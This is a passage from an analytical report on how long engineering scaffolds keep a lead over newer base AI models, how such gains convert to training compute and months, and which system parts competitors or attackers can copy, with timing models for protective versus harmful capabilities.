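| Cassi's forecaster | 0.7 points over GPT-5 | Three or four months (estimate) | Later version still among the leaders |
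| Medprompt | 81.7% to 90.2% on MedQA | Ten months | Helped GPT-4o, but its worked examples hurt o1-preview |
| MAI-DxO | As accurate as o3, with 69% lower test costs | Not tested | Savings carried over from GPT-4.1 to o3 |
| Habermas Machine | No figure in the main paper | Not tested | Mixed results from rebuilds on newer models |
| Poetiq | 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | Three weeks | 75% with GPT-5.2, on the public puzzles |
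| Princeton's hacking agent | 58% to 81%, with retries | Not tested | Not tested |
| Selection among persuasive drafts | 2.3 points for open models | No lead for Llama 3.1 8B, since GPT-4o already did as well | 0.6 points for commercial models |

A lead labelled "not tested" may have ended without anyone noticing. The two measured leads are also a poor sample, because both ended on well-known tests that AI developers try hard to do well on, while few developers report a score for mediation when they announce a new model.

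Moving a scaffold to a newer model had mixed results. Medprompt helped GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained in much the same way as GPT-4, but parts of it hindered o1-preview, which already reasoned at length. Whether a scaffold still helps seems to depend more on how the new model was trained than on how new it is.

The size of a gain is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Poetiq's 23-point gain lasted three weeks, while Medprompt's 8.5-point gain lasted ten months. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how fast models were improving on them, so their points aren't comparable.

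### Measuring a gain in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score on a test from 60% to 70%. If a similar model would need five times as much training compute to reach 70% without the scaffold, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

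They used other researchers' published results to estimate the gain from techniques such as web search, worked examples, step-by-step prompting and choosing among many answers. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives the range as 5 to 20 in its headline and 5 to 30 in its text. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, though some techniques made each answer a hundred times as expensive.

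One of their conversions concerns a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on people's judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. On the same test, a model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, the 8 points are worth

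200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much compute.

The result depends heavily on how much the larger model improved. If 200 times the compute had raised the score by only 2 points, the same 8-point gain would have been equivalent to using 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times the compute. Something similar happened when Davidson and colleagues converted the results of Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers. With majority voting added, Minerva's gain was equivalent to 6 times the training compute on a set of school mathematics problems and 1,200,000 times on a set of harder ones. They considered some of these estimates implausible. A very large figure may only mean that extra training barely improves scores on that test.

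A task-specific gain is also narrower than the same gain from training. Giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic, while a larger training run improves most of its skills. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised harness let a model with 8 billion parameters outscore one with 32 billion on a question-answering test. But it also found that such a harness can make an agent worse at solving harder problems, which one would not expect from a bigger model.

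On some tasks, the benefit of a system-level improvement has no equivalent in training compute. News search, for example, can give a forecasting model last week's inflation figure, which no amount of training on last year's data could provide. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about agents that run code or browse the web, and suggest comparing one agent design with another instead.

The gain can also change with model size. In the persuasion experiments, selecting among drafts helped open models as much as a nearly twentyfold increase in compute would. The 0.6 points it added to commercial models would match little more than a twofold increase at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, and warns that a single multiplier can appear to grow over time just because models are getting bigger.

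Newer measurements confirm that the gain depends on scale. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models with five different compute budgets, then let each one search its own training data while answering MMLU questions. On average, search helped as much as multiplying training compute by 4.9, but at the largest budget the multiplier was only 2.9. The average was 2.5 for the humanities and 6.2 for science and mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, a public model, they estimated a multiplier of 2.8 from search alone and 2.1 from voting alone, both below the 2023 range.

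These figures describe single techniques, and little is known about how gains combine. Eli and Joel, who extended the 2023 analysis for the safety organisation SaferAI, concluded that the data were too limited to forecast future gains and that experiments were needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions an estimate that improvements made after the main training are together equivalent to tripling compute every year, but calls it "purported".

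### From compute to months

Turning a compute-equivalent gain into a length of time requires another uncertain number, the rate at which models need less training to reach a given level. If the compute required halves every h months, a gain of m lasts about

h × log₂(m)

months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, which imply halving times of between six and eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at two months, based partly on subjective weights.

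| Compute-equivalent gain | Lead if compute halves every 2 months | Lead if it halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 months | 19 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 35 months |

Developers also keep increasing their training budgets, which would shorten all of these leads. Even if budgets stayed fixed, the range is far too wide to determine whether a protective tool will arrive a few months before or after a danger. The method Metaculus used for its nine-month estimate is better for this purpose because it needs no conversion into compute.

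### How a technique passes into the model

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes absorption as one of four ways that progress on models and systems leads to further progress. Sometimes developers merge the parts of a system into one model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both jobs and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, although it also learned differently, by playing only against itself.

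By 2022, researchers had found that models gave better answers when prompted to reason step by step. OpenAI later trained o1 to do this by default, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training and the longer thinking it made possible together improved results on several mathematics and science tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training and longer thinking seem to have contributed about equally.

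Step-by-step prompting took more than two years to become trained reasoning, but rivals then copied the result within months. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model in November, Alibaba released one for download a week later, and Google followed in December. Absorbing a technique into a model can therefore spread it as well as end its inventors' lead, since anyone who downloaded Alibaba's model could use trained reasoning without building anything.

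Planning and tool use have also moved from the scaffold into the model. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1* (2026) reports that developers trained models such as GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 to make plans in their reasoning and carry them out with tools. Coordination between agents may be next. Anthropic's research product used a long prompt that fixed the roles of its agents and how many to start. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that such prompts will disappear as developers train models to divide up work themselves.

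Engineers can also cause absorption deliberately. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model acts as the harness and guides another copy through a task. Before any training, this raised the average score across six settings from 68.6% with a minimal harness to 81.1%. The researchers then train the model to work in the minimal harness without the guide.

Absorption is probably slower where developers can't easily check answers. Epoch AI found large gains from reasoning in mathematics, but almost none in a test of creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Slower absorption could help explain why scaffolded forecasters seem to have kept their lead for months, while Poetiq lost its lead on checkable puzzles within weeks. For the same reason, a lead in negotiation could last longer, though nobody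 has measured one.

### Whether each new model restores the gap

If scaffolds complement models, a better model makes a good scaffold more valuable, and engineers who keep upgrading the model can stay ahead. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* takes this view of forecasting bots. It reports that in fall 2025 a simple bot modified to use agentic search came 10th, four places above the best unmodified one. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues also noted that larger models often gained more from such techniques, and that small versions of one model struggled to learn to use tools.

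Coding tests mostly show the opposite. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of elaborate harnesses over the minimal mini-SWE-agent at fixing bugs shrank as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports a similar narrowing of the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

The best evidence for complementarity comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models with three scaffolds on general research questions. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model depended most on the scaffold. Before collecting the data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on it less.

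| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: gain from OpenHands in fixing bugs | 13.6 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 points (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Hu and colleagues: gain from OpenCode in fixing bugs | 6.0 points (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 points (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion*: best harness against worst | 15.6 points (GPT-4o) | 4.4 points (Claude Opus 4 and 4.5) |
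| Starace: best scaffold against worst, harder questions | 22 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 28 points (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Starace's result is less solid than it looks. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures cuts it to 14. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, which probably made the scaffolds that plan explicitly more useful than usual. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

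Hu and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both patterns. A complicated harness helps most when the model is strong enough to use it but not strong enough to solve the task without it. At fixing bugs, OpenCode did little for the early DeepSeek-R1, more for the next few DeepSeek models, and almost nothing for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. But when the task was to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models benefited consistently, with OpenCode adding 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

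*HarnessX* (2026), which had an AI agent improve harnesses automatically, found much the same. The weakest model usually gained the most, up to 44 points on one test. But on a customer-service test where that model already scored 93.5%, it gained only 1.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 14.5.

A lead on one fixed task should therefore close eventually, but engineers can gain a new one by moving to a harder task. Whether staying ahead matters depends on the application. If a tool for checking treaties only has to reach a certain standard of reliability, the important date is when it first does so, and later improvements from a scaffold make little difference. In a contest between attackers and defenders, being ahead stays valuable however good both sides become.

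### A timing model

A simple example with invented numbers shows what a lead of a few months could achieve. Suppose base models will be able to check compliance with a treaty unaided in month 20, and to carry out a dangerous kind of cyberattack unaided in month 15. Without any extra engineering, the attack becomes possible five months before the protective tool does.

A scaffold that saves nine months brings the protective tool forward to month 11. But its builders publish the technique in month 8, and it saves attackers six months, so they could be ready as early as month 9. Attackers can't use the technique until they have heard of it and adapted it, so whether the tool is ready before they are depends on this diffusion lag.

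| Diffusion lag | Attack becomes possible | Lead of the protective tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month or less | Month 9 | −2 months |
| 3 months | Month 11 | None |
| 5 months | Month 13 | 2 months |
| 7 months or more | Month 15 | 4 months |

With a lag of seven months or more, copying gains the attackers nothing, because base models reach the dangerous level in month 15 anyway.

In general, let B and H be the months in which the beneficial and harmful capabilities would arrive unaided. Let b be the number of months that engineering gains for the beneficial side, and e the number that the harmful side actually gains after any delay in copying. The lead is

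(H − B) + (b − e)

The protective tool comes first only if b − e is larger than B − H, which is five months here. With a three-month lag, attackers gain four months, so b − e is exactly five and the two arrive together. A large b is not enough, because a better scaffold that adds three months to both b and e doesn't change the order.

The bottom row of the table looks optimistic given the observed lags for hacking tools, which were at most seven months in the case of Claude Code. Attackers may also discover the same technique independently, in which case keeping it secret would not help. This is likely for search, retries and voting because they are simple.

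A small lead is also easy to misjudge. If the estimates of the two arrival dates had independent errors with a standard deviation of three months each, a predicted lead of two months would be real only about two times in three.

### Time to build and time to adopt

The model assumes that a tool becomes useful as soon as a capable enough base model exists, but the rest of the system also takes time to build. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, developers of top-ten forecasting bots spent from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. If four months of work could begin only once the right model was available, it would use up even the largest lead in the example. Much of the work can be done earlier on an older model, but some has to be repeated. Poetiq changed its prompt and code when it moved to GPT-5.2, and a statistical correction that improved o3's forecasts made GPT-5.1's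 worse.

Adoption can take even longer. Microsoft described MAI-DxO in 2025, and when a later version of the study appeared in October 2026, the company was still planning a trial in which patients would use the system. That gap is already longer than Medprompt's lead. By the time a hospital finishes testing a scaffold, a newer model may do as well without it. The hospital could switch to the new model, but might have to repeat some of the tests.

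Harmful users often face fewer delays. A criminal can start using a tool the day it works, while a treaty-checking system is of little use until governments on both sides trust it. Suppose the protective tool in the example has a two-month lead, but governments need six months to adopt it and attackers need one month to adopt theirs. The attacks then begin three months before governments start using the protective tool.

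Governments could shorten that delay by testing an early version before the models are good enough for real inspections. They could agree on what data to share, train staff and settle who pays. If this cut the time to adopt the finished tool from six months to two, the four months saved would be at least as long as Cassi's estimated lead over GPT-5. Much of that work would still be useful after a newer model made the original scaffold unnecessary.

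## Which parts of a system competitors can copy

A system can lose its lead to a newer base model or to a competitor who copies it. Attackers can copy the system too, so it matters which parts the builders can keep to themselves.

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A train seat is both, while a published formula is neither, because anyone can use it without using it up. Software is non-rival and usually stays excludable only while it is secret. The table applies these terms to the parts of a forecasting system.

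| Part | Can someone withhold it? | Is it rival? | How a competitor could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only while secret | No | Write similar ones |
| Orchestration code | Only while secret | No | Download an open version or rebuild it |
| Published methods | No | No | Read the paper |
| Model access | Yes | Only when capacity is short | Buy access or run an open model |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Rent it |
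| Licensed data | Yes | No | Buy the same licence |
| Private data | Yes | No | Collect its own |
| Resolved questions for calibration | Mostly no | No | Take them from public forecasting sites |
| Track record | Yes | No | Make public forecasts for a year or more |
| Trust of the parties | Yes | Partly, since a dispute usually has one mediator | Earn it |

A system's builder controls few of the parts that competitors can be kept from using. The model's developer decides who may use the model, cloud companies sell the compute, and a news service will usually license its archive to anyone who pays. The builder controls its own data, track record and reputation. The parts of a mediation system divide in a similar way. The Habermas Machine learned from participants' rankings instead of resolved questions, and its developers have published that data.

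### Hobbyists near the top

In spring 2026, seven of the top ten bot makers in the Metaculus tournament were hobbyists, including two of the top three, so a bot can place near the top without a company's budget or staff. Metaculus also lists bots from the forecasting companies Preseen, Mantic and Cassi among the ten best. Hobbyists outnumber companies in these contests, so the results don't show that the two groups are equally good on average.

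The open-source bot nostreambot came 11th of 173, seven places above the best simple bot. Its licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. It takes the median of forecasts from several frontier models, using two sources of news. A competitor who downloads it still has to maintain it. Its author, Jan Flatley-Feldman, reviews its worst mistakes every month. According to Metaculus, the bot lost 80 points through one confusion over units and about 150 by missing ten questions. By comparison, only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth in spring 2026.

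Extra development time did not clearly help. In fall 2025, the hours developers reported had a correlation of only 0.08 with their scores. With 39 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.39, so a moderate benefit is possible. The spring correlation of 0.32 falls inside that range. Some effort is probably necessary, since most developers who won nothing had spent very little time, and everyone who reported 80 hours or more won a prize. Bigger teams made no visible difference in spring (correlation 0.02), according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*. Metaculus reported that four of the winning bots from the last quarter of 2024 each took less than fifteen hours to build.

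A scaffold can be valuable even if it is easy to build. In Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came 8th in early 2025, while the simple bot with GPT-4o came 44th.

Competitors can also buy good search. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.47 points per question and AskNews 3.23, with margins of error of several points. Three set-ups scored so low that their confidence intervals did not overlap with that of AskNews, so developers can choose badly, but no provider was clearly the best. AskNews had looked better than its rivals in early 2025, but later seasons did not confirm this. An exclusive contract with one of these providers would therefore be unlikely to protect a forecaster's lead.

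### Leaked and imitated harnesses

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in an update to Claude Code. The file pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found it the same day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that other people put copies on GitHub within hours, and that the copies quickly gathered tens of thousands of stars and forks. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed "human error". Claude Code's source had already leaked once, just over a year earlier, and outside developers had reverse-engineered the tool.

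The leak revealed the harness and several unreleased features. Anyone who copied the code still needed a model to run it with. No study has measured whether the leak helped competitors catch up.

Competitors also imitate each other's harnesses without leaked code. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses, using a circulating copy of Claude Code's. They had examined eight of the eleven three months earlier, so they could see which features had spread since. OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which a user's own program can intervene, and could import sessions and settings from Claude Code. Read-only planning modes had spread from two of the four harnesses made by model developers to all four. Comments in the code of another harness, Hermes, credit four rivals for particular features.

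The leak may not explain any of this, because users can see hook names and planning modes without the source code. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a distinctive feature now loses half its competitive value within weeks. Their two snapshots, taken three months apart, show that some features spread within that time, but they can't establish a rate measured in weeks. The researchers also read the code without running it, so they don't know whether the copied features improved performance.

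Some harnesses work well on models other than the one they were built for. In an experiment cited by Barbaste and colleagues, Lin and co-authors generated a harness automatically and found that it carried over to four model families. Its long-term memory raised the score on a software-bug benchmark by 5.6 percentage points and its tools raised it by 3.3, while its system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a competitor would gain more from copying the code than the prompt.

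### Advantages that might last

**Private data.** Private data plausibly protects a forecaster's lead, but no study has shown that it does. Bridgewater's best set-up used both the firm's own news collection and a better search provider, so it is hard to tell how much the collection contributed. Private data should matter most for questions inside an organisation, such as whether a project will finish on time. Metaculus found no study that gave AI forecasters internal documents and tested them on such questions. It warns that they could do notably worse on these questions because models learn mostly from public data.

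The evidence that specialised training data helps is stronger. In the British persuasion experiments, a reward model trained on earlier conversations made open models more persuasive. In a backtest by Mantic, fine-tuning an open-weight OpenAI model for forecasting raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. But neither result shows an advantage that a determined rival couldn't buy. A competitor could collect similar conversations for roughly £100,000, and Mantic's model only matched Gemini 3 Pro, which anyone could pay to use.

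**Exclusive access to a strong model** can give a group a large advantage, but only until a competing model catches up. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. In mid-2026, leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

A model's developer has two further advantages that nobody has measured. It can adjust its harness on the day a new model comes out. OpenAI can do this with Codex, which gets its instructions for each model from the company's servers. A developer could also fine-tune its best model for forecasting or mediation. Metaculus found no test of how much this would improve a closed frontier model, since outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to run one.

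**Track record and institutional acceptance.** A newcomer can copy a forecasting bot's code in a day but can't copy its past results. In spring 2026, after a full season of 297 questions, the confidence intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide. Halving that width would take four times as many questions, or sixteen months of tournaments. FutureSearch's bot had a high enough average for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and came 41st. A record may become less relevant when the developer switches to a new model.

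Institutions seem to have begun accepting AI forecasters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of human experts. All three companies had competed in Metaculus tournaments, so a public record may have helped. But Bright Line Watch accepted all three at once, which gives little reason to think that the first company accepted can keep competitors out.

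Acceptance inside an organisation might better protect a system from competitors. Metaculus thinks fitting forecasts into people's work is now a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Companies' internal prediction markets have failed because of technical costs, upkeep, disruption to working relationships and the difficulty of writing good questions. A system that solved these problems for one ministry might be hard to replace, though no study has tested this.

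### When the parties want to read the code

Clients can judge a forecasting system by its past results. Two governments choosing an AI mediator may have no comparable record to check, and each may worry that the system favours the other. They might accept only a system whose prompts, code and voting rule they can read, and anyone who can read these can copy them.

This dilemma is less serious for the code than it looks. If competitors can rebuild a harness within months, secrecy protects it only briefly, and people may not use it at all unless it is open. A bigger problem for an AI mediator is that each party could run its own copy in private and try hundreds of opening statements until one produced a favourable deal, whereas rehearsing this way is harder with a human mediator.

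The operator could also keep the system unpublished and let experts from each side read the code under a confidentiality agreement. It would then have to prove that the same code was running during the talks. This might suit two governments, but it would not reassure thousands of people in a public consultation.

Reading the code also reveals little about how the model will behave. An open-weight model would let each side run its own tests for bias, but it would probably be some months behind the best closed models.

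### Three ways to release a system

Developers can publish an entire system, as Flatley-Feldman did with nostreambot. Metaculus has done much the same with its simple bots, whose prompt has the model state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". Anyone can then check or improve the system, but its developer can't withdraw it. ThreatBook discontinued the open version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers had adopted it, but copies stayed online.

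A second option is to publish the method and keep the code, data or access private. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, has publicly described how the bot runs several research processes in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. The code is private, so outsiders can't easily check this description, and Metaculus repeats it without endorsing it as an explanation of the bot's success. Bridgewater similarly described its pipeline in detail but kept its news collection private. This option suits a company that wants credit for its ideas, but it does less to prevent misuse, because attackers can use a published search method without the private news archive.

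eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* argues that these choices reveal where a company thinks its advantage lies. On this view, OpenAI publishes parts of its harness because it relies more on its models, pace and distribution, while Anthropic kept its own closed because it considered the orchestration valuable. That is plausible, but a company may also keep code private to hide unfinished features. Nor is the industry simply becoming more open, since Google has announced that a closed product will succeed its open-source Gemini CLI.

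The third option is to give a system to defenders first. Security researchers already do this with information about software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The developers of an AI repair tool could offer it to the maintainers of important software some months before releasing it to everyone.

Someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and might overlook the small projects that need the most help. Including more organisations would reach more of these projects but make a leak more likely. If each of 50 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking the tool, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The defenders' head start also ends if someone else builds an equivalent tool. If a competitor did so in three months, a planned six-month head start would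 last only three months.

### Parts that attackers can't use

In the timing model, a technique that saves both sides the same number of months doesn't change which capability arrives first. Developers who want the protective tool to come first need to speed up something that helps the tool's users more than it helps attackers.

Suppose two countries agree to limit large AI training runs and let an AI auditor read their data centres' electricity records. The table compares what each part of the auditor would do for the countries and for a hacker.

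| Part | Use to the two countries | Use to a hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Search and orchestration | Compare thousands of records | Find and test targets |
| Strong model | Notice suspicious patterns | Plan and carry out an intrusion |
| Past cases with known answers | Measure how often the auditor raises false alarms | Little |
| Confidential records | Show whether each country is complying | Little, unless stolen |
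| Both countries' consent | Give the auditor access and make its findings count | None |

A hacker who copied the auditor's code would have a good tool for reading documents, but no access to the records and no right to request them. Work on the last three parts therefore helps attackers much less than improving search would. That work includes agreeing on a data format and collecting test cases, which engineers can help with, and negotiating the terms of access, which depends mainly on diplomats.

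The records still need protection, because a thief could use them to find each country's most valuable computers. An auditor that depends on confidential records is hard for an outsider to misuse, but the parties who agree to it can still use it to harm everyone else, as the members of a price-fixing cartel could.
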